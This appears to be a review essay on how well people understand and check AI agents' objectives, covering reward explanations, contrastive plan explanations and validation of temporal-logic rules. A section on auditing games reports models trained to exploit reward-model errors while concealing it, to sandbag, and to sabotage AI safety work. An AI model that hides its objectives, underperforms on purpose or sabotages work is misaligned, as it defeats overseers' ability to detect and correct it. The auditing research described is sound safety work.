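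*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared reward explanations by measuring people's understanding and workload in settings whose reward functions had different numbers of features. With more features, people understood the reward function less well and needed more effort. Direct information worked well regardless of the number of features, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions were the next best for understanding. When the reward function was complex, they also reduced workload, and people rated them more favourably.

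The success of direct information needs to be interpreted with some care, because two of the four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed ask people to report the agent's features or weights, and a list of weights already contains the answers. Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, which includes this line of work, found that such measures of agreement have two separate components. One is whether the person and the agent have similar features and weights, and the other is whether they would behave similarly. A person could therefore do well on the first and badly on the second.

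The thesis also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving the explanation, and how many robots shared the work. Across these experiments, fuller information again took more effort. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the person using them.

### How much detail people can use

An abstraction saves effort by leaving things out, so it would help to know how much it can leave out before people misunderstand the agent. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put numbers on this. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a simplified map that divided the squares into between one and eight coloured regions. To make the maps, the researchers used a method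 called the information bottleneck, which looks for the grouping Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is its region. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits of information the region gives about the reward. I(X;Z), the map's complexity, is the number of bits the region gives about which square X is. A map with a single region has a complexity of 0 bits, and one with two regions of about equal size has a complexity of about 1 bit. The parameter β (beta) sets how heavily the method penalises complexity, so a higher β gives fewer, larger regions.

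The researchers also measured distortion, the average squared error of someone who predicts each square's reward as well as the map allows. Maps with more regions usually have less distortion, so to separate the two, the researchers made some maps that grouped squares by row or column instead of by reward. These maps were just as complex as the ones grouped by reward but much less informative.

The analysis covered 45 of the 51 people who took part in the grid experiment. Participants ranked squares by reward and drew the best path, and they did worse on both tasks as distortion rose. The correlation between distortion and the ranking score was −0.83 on a grid with random rewards and −0.97 on one where rewards fell off smoothly from a single best square. The correlations for the path score were weaker, at −0.68 and −0.63. Complexity increased workload, and the researchers estimated that going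 from a one-colour map to one with 2 bits of complexity would raise a person's workload score from about 80 to about 147.

A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours instead of squares. Participants studied a map of how much each colour was worth and then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Less distortion again went with better rankings, but it no longer had a significant effect on the paths. The extra step of carrying information from the map to the grid may explain this, though some people also found the best path by luck.

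Leaving out detail can hide an agent's mistake or make a correct agent look mistaken. Suppose the coffee robot had learned a small penalty for passing near the laptop. A coarse map might group the squares around the laptop with the empty table, and the person checking the robot would wrongly conclude that it ignores laptops. A finer map would show her the penalty but give her more to read. Sanneman and colleagues suggest starting from the highest acceptable workload, then choosing the map with the least distortion at that level of complexity.

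### Reading a goal and writing one

Ordinary people can be very good at predicting what an agent will do when its world is simple and the explanation states its goal in full. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, another robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and charging its battery. Most participants had never taken a course on AI.

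Fifteen people saw a correct specification for each task and chose which of three videos matched it. One version of the specification listed goals, which were facts that had to be true at the end. The other listed rewards, which were points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true, for example 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Participants picked the right video 93% of the time from the goals and 91% of the time from the rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45. Guessing would have given 33%. Workload and time did not differ significantly either, although 80% of participants said that the rewards were more challenging.

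Writing a specification was much harder. Another 15 people watched a video and tried to specify the robot's behaviour. Only 18% of their goals were correct, compared with 47% of their reward tables. The most common mistake was to list something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it put down at the end. Five more people, whose videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a simpler version of the suitcase task, both figures were 67%. Rani and colleagues therefore found no support for the common belief that ordinary people handle goals better than rewards, even though people strongly preferred goals and wrote them faster.

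These results are encouraging for explanations. People who struggle to write down what they want may still be able to read an agent's objective and see what it will lead to, which is the skill required to check a learned objective. But the evidence is preliminary because the samples were small, different people did the reading and the writing, and each task had only six or seven facts and no element of chance. Every specification in the reading task was also correct, so nobody had to find a mistake.

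The 91% here and the 35% in the Ms. Pacman study are less contradictory than they look, because the participants did different tasks. Rani and colleagues gave participants the whole objective and had them infer the behaviour. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants had to infer the objective from a brief view of the behaviour or of what produced it, which is harder because several objectives fit the same evidence. The comparison favours stating the objective whenever possible.

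An agent may learn its reward function as a neural network, with no short list of features or weights. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a type of explanation for such cases, designed to help people detect a mismatch with their own values. The explanation compares two short paths from the same starting point and gives the reward for each. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a person might guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The study showed that another neural network, standing in for a person, could learn from such pairs to predict rewards better, but it did not test the explanations on people.

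## Noticing that an agent's goal differs from one's own

In a mismatch detection task, a person knows what she wants and has to say whether an agent's plan serves it. She has to recognise the agent's goal and also compare the plan with what she would have chosen herself, which may mean thinking of plans the agent never mentioned.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* provides the most direct evidence that explanations help people notice that an agent's goal differs from their own. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The study included both sound and mistaken objectives and randomly assigned people to receive explanations or not.

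### A delivery robot with the wrong priorities

The robot in this study has to deliver a package inside a building. It tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of areas where it would disturb people. These aims often conflict, because the quickest route may run past obstacles or through private offices. Like the coffee robot, it scores each plan with a weighted sum, but it adds up costs instead of rewards and picks the plan with the lowest expected total.

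Each participant received a cost profile, a price list that stood in for her wishes. It might set a price of $1 for each second of travel, plus an amount for each expected collision and each intrusion. She then saw three plans, each on a different map, and judged whether each was the best available plan under her cost profile, rating her confidence from 0 to 4. The robot had planned with her cost profile in half of the scenarios and with randomly chosen prices that did not match hers in the rest, but she was not told which were which. There were 48 different questions in total, three scenarios for each of 16 cost profiles.

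Everyone saw the robot's plan drawn on the map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and one group also received explanations. The comparison group therefore knew more than people who simply watch a robot, and any benefit must come from what the explanations added to this information.

The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded seven who could not give a reasonable total cost for the robot's plans or who failed a deliberately easy question. That left 50 people who received explanations and 49 who did not. Together they gave 297 answers.

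### How the robot picks alternatives to mention

The explanations follow a template. The robot describes an alternative plan, saying how much it would improve some objectives and how much it would worsen others. It ends with "I decided not to do that because" the improvement is not worth the deterioration.

The system finds alternatives by taking the objectives one at a time. For travel time, it looks for plans quicker than the chosen one by at least a set amount. Among those, it selects the plan that does best on the remaining objectives, using the robot's weights for them and giving travel time very little weight. It then does the same for collisions and for intrusiveness, so a person sees up to three alternatives. If no plan can improve on an objective, the system tells the person that the chosen plan's value for it is already the best possible.

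An invented example shows how this exposes a mismatch. Suppose a participant's cost profile charges $1 per second and $100 per expected collision, but the robot planned with $200 per collision. There are three equally intrusive routes.

| Route | Travel time | Expected collisions | Cost with the robot's weights | Cost with her profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 300 seconds | 0.2 | $340 | $320 |
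| Storeroom | 240 seconds | 0.6 | $360 | $300 |
| Loading bay | 200 seconds | 1.3 | $460 | $330 |

The robot takes the corridor, although the storeroom route would cost her $20 less. Without an explanation, she can work out that the corridor costs $320, but to compare the two she would have to find the storeroom route on the map and estimate its collisions herself. With an explanation, she learns that the robot could arrive 60 seconds sooner by the storeroom, with 0.4 more expected collisions. At her prices, the time saved is worth $60 and the extra collisions cost $40, so she should reject the robot's plan.

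The alternatives a person sees depend on how large an improvement the system looks for. If it looks for very small improvements, the alternatives may be nearly identical to the chosen plan and teach her little. If it looks for large ones, it may skip the plan she would prefer. In this example, if the system had required a saving of at least 90 seconds, it would have offered only the loading bay. She would have correctly calculated that this route was worse than the corridor, and approved the corridor. The method softens the requirement by penalising plans that fall short instead of ruling them out, but it does not specify how to set the required improvement or the penalty. It therefore does not guarantee that a person with different priorities will see the plan she would prefer.

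### How many mismatches people caught

The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct. (The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.) Their estimates give this equation:

log odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 × E − 1.01 × M

E is 1 for people who received explanations and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the robot planned with the wrong weights and 0 otherwise. For someone judging a misaligned plan without an explanation, the log odds are 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, so the odds are 0.77 and the probability is 0.77 ÷ 1.77, or 44%. An explanation raises the log odds to 1.08, the odds to 2.94 and the probability to 75%.

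The table below shows the same calculation for the other cases. All its figures are calculated from the published model, because the paper does not report how many answers of each kind were correct.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned plans rejected (detection rate) | 44% | 75% |
| Sound plans accepted | 68% | 89% |
| Sound plans rejected (false alarm rate) | 32% | 11% |
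| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The percentages are for a typical participant answering a typical question, because the model accounts for differences in participants' ability and question difficulty. Averaged over all participants and questions, they would be up to two percentage points closer to 50%.

Without explanations, people could barely tell the two kinds of plan apart. They rejected 44% of the misaligned plans and 32% of the sound ones, so their verdicts were right about 56% of the time. Approving every plan would have scored 50%. With explanations, people were right about 82% of the time, a large improvement whose exact size is uncertain. If the other two estimates are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations is compatible with a detection rate from 61% to 85%.

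When they discuss this result, Sukkerd and colleagues describe people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct". That figure (e^1.34) is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, as they correctly state in their results section. People with explanations were about 1.7 times as likely as people without them to be right about a misaligned plan (75% against 44%) and 1.3 times as likely to be right about a sound one (89% against 68%).

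The table also suggests, though less strongly than it appears to, that explanations helped people tell sound plans from misaligned ones without making them more inclined to approve. That would be good news for the safeguard. But the equation adds the same 1.34 for both kinds of plan, so it assumes that explanations help equally with each. If explanations also made people more willing to approve, they would help more with sound plans than with misaligned ones. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind, but 297 answers are not many for detecting one. If it exists, the true detection rate with explanations is below 75%. The counts of correct answers for each group and each kind of plan would settle whether it does.

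In this study, explanations raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. The published estimates put confidence at about 2.8 out of 4 without explanations and 0.42 higher with them. But people were just as confident about misaligned plans as about sound ones, although they misjudged the misaligned plans much more often. The researchers also combined accuracy and confidence into a score that counts the confidence rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. For misaligned plans judged without explanations, the estimated score was −0.24, which means that people's total confidence in wrong answers slightly exceeded their total confidence in right ones. With explanations, the score was 1.48.

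### How far the result reaches

The participants were given their preferences in dollars, and the researchers had tested beforehand that they could apply a cost profile. They were also practised at online tasks, each having completed more than 50,000. Once they could see the plan and its alternatives, they mostly had to do arithmetic. Few people could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a collision, so someone checking her own robot would have to work out her preferences while reading the explanation.

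The wording might then matter more than it did here. Each of the robot's explanations ends with the claim that the alternative is not worth it. A participant with a price list can check this claim, but someone unsure of her priorities may accept it. But being asked to weigh a minute against a higher chance of collision might also help her work out her priorities. We can't tell which effect would be stronger, because the study fixed its participants' preferences in advance.

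The study also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the alternatives. People in the explanation group saw one to three extra plans with their consequences already calculated, so a participant could have ignored the robot's reasoning, compared the consequences and chosen the best plan. A third group that saw the alternatives without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributed. If it contributed nothing, a designer could leave it out and show people only the plans and their consequences. In either case, the calculated consequences have to be accurate, as they were in this study. If the robot underestimated how often it would hit things in the storeroom, the same error would skew both its plan and the explanation people used to judge that plan.

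In every mismatch, the robot and the participant weighted three objectives differently, and everyone knew what those objectives were. The robot gave some weight to each, so no participant faced a robot that ignored something she cared about. The coffee robot made that more serious mistake when it ignored distance from the laptop. An explanation of this type would expose the mistake only if the designers had listed that distance as an objective, because otherwise the system would never search for a plan that improves on it.

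Even in these favourable conditions, people given explanations missed about a quarter of the misaligned plans. Half of the plans in the study were misaligned, which is far more than one would hope for in practice. If only 10 in every 100 were misaligned and people judged them as accurately as in the study, a person with explanations would catch seven or eight of the 10 but also reject about 10 of the 90 sound plans, so more than half of her rejections would be mistaken. She would still do better than without explanations, when she would catch about four misaligned plans and reject about 29 sound ones.

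Someone who works with one robot for a long time sees several of its plans. If her verdicts were independent, she would approve three misaligned plans in a row less than 2% of the time, but she would also object to at least one of three sound plans about 30% of the time. As with the coffee robot, seeing good plans in some settings would also teach her little about its plans in others.

One remedy is to choose the situations deliberately. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) shows mathematically how to build a short test to determine whether a robot's values match a person's. The test could be a set of questions about which action or outcome the robot prefers. The theory assumes that the person's reward function is a weighted sum of features that she and the robot share, which again excludes the missing laptop. The paper leaves a full study with human users to future work.

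### Experts searching for a hidden objective

In the delivery study, the screen listed the robot's objectives, and only their weights were unknown. Someone checking a large language model has no such list, and the model may have learned an objective that nobody has thought of. Researchers use auditing games to study whether experts can find such an objective. One group trains a model to have a specific flaw, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

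In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four human teams played a game in which they investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its own training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned this. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would rate highly. These predictions contain errors, which a language model can exploit to earn reward. The researchers trained their model on invented documents that described about 50 such errors, then trained it to exploit most of them in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it recommended films at the end of unrelated answers and wrote whole numbers with needless decimal places.

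This mistaken objective is hard to recognise from behaviour because a film recommendation and a stray decimal look like unrelated quirks, and the auditor has to find what connects them. In the delivery study, by contrast, participants never had to come up with a hypothesis.

Asking such a model to explain itself may not help. Sheshadri and colleagues built a replica from the publicly available Llama 3.3 70B and compared its answers before and after the stage of training that taught it concealment. In one test conversation, the replica was asked why it had stated a figure both as a percentage and as odds. Before that stage, it correctly attributed the habit to errors in reward models. Afterwards, it described the format as "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". A reader with no other evidence would probably find the false explanation more believable than the true one.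 An automated system that questioned the replica in many different ways almost never obtained an admission.

Less direct methods had some success with the original model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues reported that information about the reward-model errors appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues got more promising results on the replica with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They found one feature that was active when the replica exploited several different errors. They did not run a game with the replica, so they do not know whether finding this feature would have led a human team to the objective.

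All four teams in the 2025 game examined the same flawed model, so the game could not measure how often experts would wrongly report a flaw in a sound one. More evidence of this kind is hard to collect. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, auditors differ in skill, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics. These difficulties are one reason Anthropic has turned to AI auditors, which solved the same game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many of them pooled their findings.

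Later games have mixed sound models or work with flawed ones, and people have often done badly at telling them apart. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team had to judge whether models were concealing abilities. It judged one of five models correctly, and two of five after it gained more access. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at recognising deliberately sabotaged research and fully identified only 17% of the flaws. Neither game involved a hidden objective that a model had learned, so they are evidence about how hard it is to audit AI systems and their work in general.

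The human side did much better in a game closer to the 2025 one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and kept two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models and wrote reports on them. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this about 3% of the time. He put the chance that a model was trying to do damage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

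The automated agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost the evidence against the other two when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report, partly because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

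He could also read the models' own reasoning, which works as an explanation when it is accurate. In one conversation, a saboteur's reasoning said "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Treutlein and colleagues think he would probably have succeeded without such statements, because he also found openly destructive actions by all three models. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, and they expect subtler sabotage that could pass for honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

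## Judging whether a formal rule guarantees what was intended

People checking the delivery robot had only one plan to judge, but people checking a norm written in temporal logic have to judge every behaviour it permits, most of which they will never see. The norm is invalid if even one of these behaviours is unacceptable, so seeing good ones, however many, is not enough to show that it is valid.

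Software can't judge whether a formal rule guarantees what somebody intended unless they have already written down what they want in another form. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which is about AI systems that write programs, says "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Many researchers whose agents learn rules in temporal logic have assumed that people can check these rules, because every symbol has an exact meaning and anyone who knows the notation can translate a formula into English. Ho Chit Siu of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who led an early experiment on this, told MIT News (2023) that researchers were confusing precise meaning with interpretability to humans.

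### A rule that permits a losing path

The main experiments use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to the operators F and G. F[0,8] means "at some step from 0 to 8", and G[0,8] means "at every step from 0 to 8". Here is an invented game small enough to check by hand.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | next to red | Red robot | next to red | |
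| Row 2 | | next to red | next to red | next to red | |
| Row 1 | Blue robot | | | | Flag |

The blue robot moves one square up, down, left or right at each step, and the red robot never moves. Blue wins if it reaches the flag within eight steps without entering the red robot's square or any square next to it. The game ends when blue reaches the flag. Suppose blue has learned this rule:

F[0,8](column = 5 ∧ row = 1) ∧ G[0,8](row ≤ 2)

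In English, the rule is "reach the flag within eight steps, and stay out of the top row throughout". The straight path along row 1 obeys the rule and wins in four steps. The blue robot can also obey it in six steps by going up to row 2, moving right to column 5 and coming down to the flag. That path passes directly beneath the red robot, so blue loses and the rule is invalid. Changing "row ≤ 2" to "row ≤ 1" would make it valid.

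Of the 17 six-step routes the rule permits, 13 lose. But the shortest route is safe, so someone who pictures only that one will approve the rule. A rule can also fail by being impossible to satisfy. With F[0,3] in place of F[0,8], no path would satisfy this rule, because the flag is four steps away.

To read a formal rule, people only need to know the symbols, which they can learn quickly if the formulas are simple. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) gave members of the public about ten minutes of training in a menu-based version of temporal logic. Participants then had to match formal queries with descriptions or videos of a driving agent. On four of the six questions, about 90% of participants chose correctly from four options.

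To validate the rule, a person has to think of the detour through row 2, which the rule doesn't mention, and combine the rule's two parts, each of which looks sensible by itself. *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (2015), an exploratory study of people reading sets of business rules, found that people had mostly minor problems with single rules but usually missed the hidden consequences of several rules together.

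### Checking rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used a grid version of capture the flag to test how well people validate formal rules. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, or that it was invalid either because no plan could satisfy it or because it permitted a loss.

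The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool of the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 short rules (17 to 49 symbols) drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer got another $25.

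On average, participants judged 45% of the rules correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would have given about 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

### The bias towards approval

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones when the rule was valid (Cohen's d = 0.82, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation), but more wrong answers than right ones when the rule permitted a loss (d = −1.12). Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias.

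The second figure suggests bias because the same people were mostly right about valid rules. It would not be evidence of bias by itself, since anyone guessing among three answers is wrong two-thirds of the time. Participants may also have recognised more bad rules than their accuracy on those rules suggests, because the scoring gave no credit to someone who said that no plan could satisfy a rule when the rule in fact permitted a loss, even though that person had noticed something wrong with it.

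Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In the small game above, they would spot the straight path and approve the rule. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record how people reached their answers. Siu and colleagues also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information. Affirmation bias also occurs outside robots' rules. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) that programmers judging machine-written checks on code were right about 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

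These errors are the worse kind for an explanation meant as a safeguard, because approving a bad rule lets the agent act on it, whereas wrongly rejecting a sound rule only delays the agent.

### Plain English and expertise

Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and the rest in English, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. The format made no significant difference to how accurately participants validated the rules, although they preferred the English version and several wrote that it helped to have the symbols spelled out. This suggests that the notation was not the main obstacle.

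This matters for rule summaries, which are usually in English. Wording may still matter, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But in the small game, translating the formula into English adds no information about the detour through row 2, so the reader still has to find it.

Rule complexity, measured by number of symbols and depth of nesting, did not significantly predict accuracy either. There was a slight trend towards more errors on complex rules, and the rules covered only a narrow range of complexity, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer rule sets that a working robot would need.

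Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its correlation with participants' scores was 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with the field. These 13 were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were only very slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.12). So an expert's confidence in a verdict gave almost no indication of whether it was correct. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small difference, but only a much larger one would help someone decide whether to rely on an expert's approval.

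Siu and colleagues also checked how often researchers had tested their claims about interpretability. They searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that formal specifications were interpretable to humans. Three of these cited relevant social science research but did not use it in their methods. None of the 25 tested whether people other than its authors could interpret the specifications it produced. The search was small, but it fits the much larger count by Suh and colleagues.

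### Judging one path at a time

An earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), offers a partial check on the affirmation bias. It examined how people understand linear temporal logic, the version without numerical time limits. Three of its four rounds asked participants whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. The participants in these rounds were 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. In one example, a panel of red, green and blue lights goes through a series of states, and participants judged whether "eventually, red is always on" was true of that series.

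Checking a single given sequence against a formula is much easier than validation, because the person doesn't need to search for others. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people did better than those in the team's own experiment. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones, except in one round for sequences that did not satisfy the formula. The 57 students seemed to find such sequences harder than ones that did satisfy it.

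The reanalysis supports the capture-the-flag result, but less strongly than it first appears to. One of the rounds had only 11 people, so the lack of a significant difference may simply reflect the small sample. The pattern could also come from misreading the operator "until", rather than from a general tendency to approve. This misreading caused 40 of the 82 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in these questions. "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but many people thought that red could stay on forever. Someone who believes this accepts sequences that she should reject, even if she has no tendency to approve. The choice of formulas could therefore have produced much of the asymmetry.

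People made mistakes even when they only had to translate formulas into English. About 23% of the first group's translations were wrong, compared with 15% of the researchers' and 24% of the later students'. Writing formulas was harder, with error rates of 47%, 28% and 47% in the same order. One misreading shows how a rule can permit something that nobody has in mind. The formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the requirement applies only when the light is on.

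Greenman and colleagues saw a kind of confirmation bias in these answers. They thought people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one sequence that satisfied the formula and one that violated it.

### Making people show examples

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which Siu also worked on, tested a similar idea with a simpler game. A blue robot had 30 steps to reach a target without coming within one square of the red players. Each participant judged ten rules, and the only possible answers were valid and invalid. The rules were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

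One group had to draw example paths before answering. Calling a rule valid required three paths that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one path that obeyed it and lost. A second group did the same, but software checked each path and rejected any that broke the rule. The third group judged the rules without drawing paths.

The study had 55 participants. For the main analysis, the researchers excluded four people who were in a separate think-aloud group and eight who had given up, for example by spending less than a minute on each question.

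| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules without drawing paths | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.453). The F statistic printed beside this p-value is probably a misprint, since it would imply a p-value of about 0.92, but neither value is significant. Drawing paths took about twice as long, with no clear gain.

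The groups were small, however. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing paths with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The improvement could therefore still be large enough to be useful, though not dramatic.

### Good examples of bad rules

In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. People who drew paths that obeyed the rule were more often right in their verdict when the rule was valid, but more often wrong when it was invalid.

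This makes sense given what each answer required. Someone who understands an invalid rule well can easily draw three paths that obey it and win, and then approve it. In the small game, she might draw the straight path and two harmless variations. Someone who understands the rule badly might overlook the ban on the top row, draw a path that runs into the red robot there, and declare the rule invalid. Her verdict is correct, but she bases it on a path that the rule forbids. Hurley and colleagues conclude that being able to produce paths shows an understanding of the constraints but does not translate directly into an ability to validate. Some of the correct verdicts on bad rules also appear, from their data, to have been lucky.

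Feedback on each path removes this kind of luck, because the software would reject the path through the top row. But it doesn't show people which path to try next. Everyone in the feedback group could confirm that a winning path obeyed the rule, and someone looking for reasons to approve would want that confirmation.

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur in the second study, where a rule's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. The change from three answers to two may have contributed, or the first result may have depended on the particular rules in that experiment. The second study was also less able to detect a bias because it had fewer participants and asked each of them a third as many questions. The evidence for an affirmation bias in checking formal rules therefore comes mainly from one experiment, with some support from the reanalysis and the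 study of programmers.

### Why 45% and 65% are hard to compare

Overall accuracy was 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but guessing would have scored 33% in the first and 50% in the second. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100, the two averages become 18 and 30. People still did better in the second experiment, but by 12 points rather than 20.

Even this comparison makes the second result look better than it should, because Hurley and colleagues left out the people who gave up, whereas the first experiment's average covers everyone who completed it. The second game was also simpler, because blue didn't have to bring anything home, although its rules were longer. Neither number estimates how often people would correctly validate a real robot's rules, but in both experiments people were wrong far too often for their approval to count as an assurance of safety.

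### The case for the defence

Researchers who favour formal rules can object that these experiments did not test them fairly. Most participants were novices, who would not normally approve a robot's specification. The games were abstract, each person took part in only one session, and the task was very demanding, since overlooking a single path made the answer wrong. Both teams accept much of this. Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how people would perform with real robots, and Siu told MIT News that the result was not a reason to abandon formal specifications.

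The point about novices is only partly convincing. Familiarity with the field helped a little in the first experiment but not significantly in the second, where only seven participants rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale. But as Siu and colleagues point out, experts in formal methods don't usually validate rules by hand. They write specifications and let software check them, so they may lack practice at finding bad cases.

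Experts who have time to review specifications carefully seem to do much better. In *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of programming problems with formal specifications, pairs of experts reviewed 152 statements of what a correct program must produce, none of which software could test automatically. A statement was incomplete if it would also accept wrong output, much as an invalid rule permits a losing path. The two reviewers initially agreed on 131 of the statements (86%). They discussed the other 21 and found that ten were incomplete. They identified 13 incomplete statements in total, so they had initially agreed on only three of them.

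If all 21 disagreements were about completeness, then for ten incomplete statements, one of the two reviewers had initially missed the problem. That is 10 misses in 26 individual judgements, so the detection rate was at most 62%, since both reviewers may have overlooked other errors. The remaining 11 disagreements would be false alarms, a rate of about 4%. These experts could tell good specifications from bad ones far better than chance, but individually they leaned towards approval. That may have been reasonable, since over 90% of the statements were sound, but it also means that one expert's approval was much less informative than the agreement of two.

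*AuXSpec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having people read specifications. One author reviewed 300 programming problems written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Of the 14 specification errors found, nine were found only through this review, although a computer had already accepted a proof involving each faulty statement. The proofs were valid, but the statements didn't express what was intended. The reviewer had to produce a test case that exposed each error, which guards against false alarms. But the total number of errors is unknown, so the study can't provide a detection rate.

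The objection about single sessions is harder to assess. Longer courses in which students actively work through problems improve learning, and they might improve validation too. In the second experiment, people did no better on later questions than on earlier ones, but they answered only ten questions, which is much less practice than a course would provide.

The abstract games had to be simple so that every question had a correct answer. This makes them easier than real validation in one way and harder in another. The conditions for winning were easy to write down, so a computer could have checked the rules by itself. People matter as validators when their wishes are not easy to write down, and then the task is harder. But someone checking rules for her own kitchen knows what tends to go wrong there, and might think at once of the laptop.

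The task was demanding because it tested whether people can confirm from a readable rule that an agent will be safe. To do that, they must check that the rule permits no unsafe behaviour. A more modest claim is that readable rules help people catch some mistakes, perhaps with software that looks for bad cases and shows them to people. Neither experiment tested this claim, since every participant saw a rule in some form and none had such software.

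### Asking people to confirm a restatement

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest successor, *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), presents a system that changes what people have to check. A user writes a requirement in English, and a language model turns it into a formula in signal temporal logic. The system then translates the formula back into English without using the original requirement, and the user accepts or corrects this restatement.

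One example concerns a blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model's first formula used F ("eventually") where it needed G ("always"), so the restatement said that the blind would be closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The mistake is easy to see in that form because the user only has to compare two sentences, rather than search through everything the formula permits. A correction from the user then fixes it.

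Real users tried the system with 40 requirements and seven language models, in 280 sessions. They accepted a formula in 202 of them (72%), ranging from 3 out of 40 with the weakest model to all 40 with one of the stronger models. Ye and Yin do not report how many of these formulas were correct. They did have experts audit 634 accepted formulas, 629 of which were correct, but an automated judge, rather than users, had accepted those.

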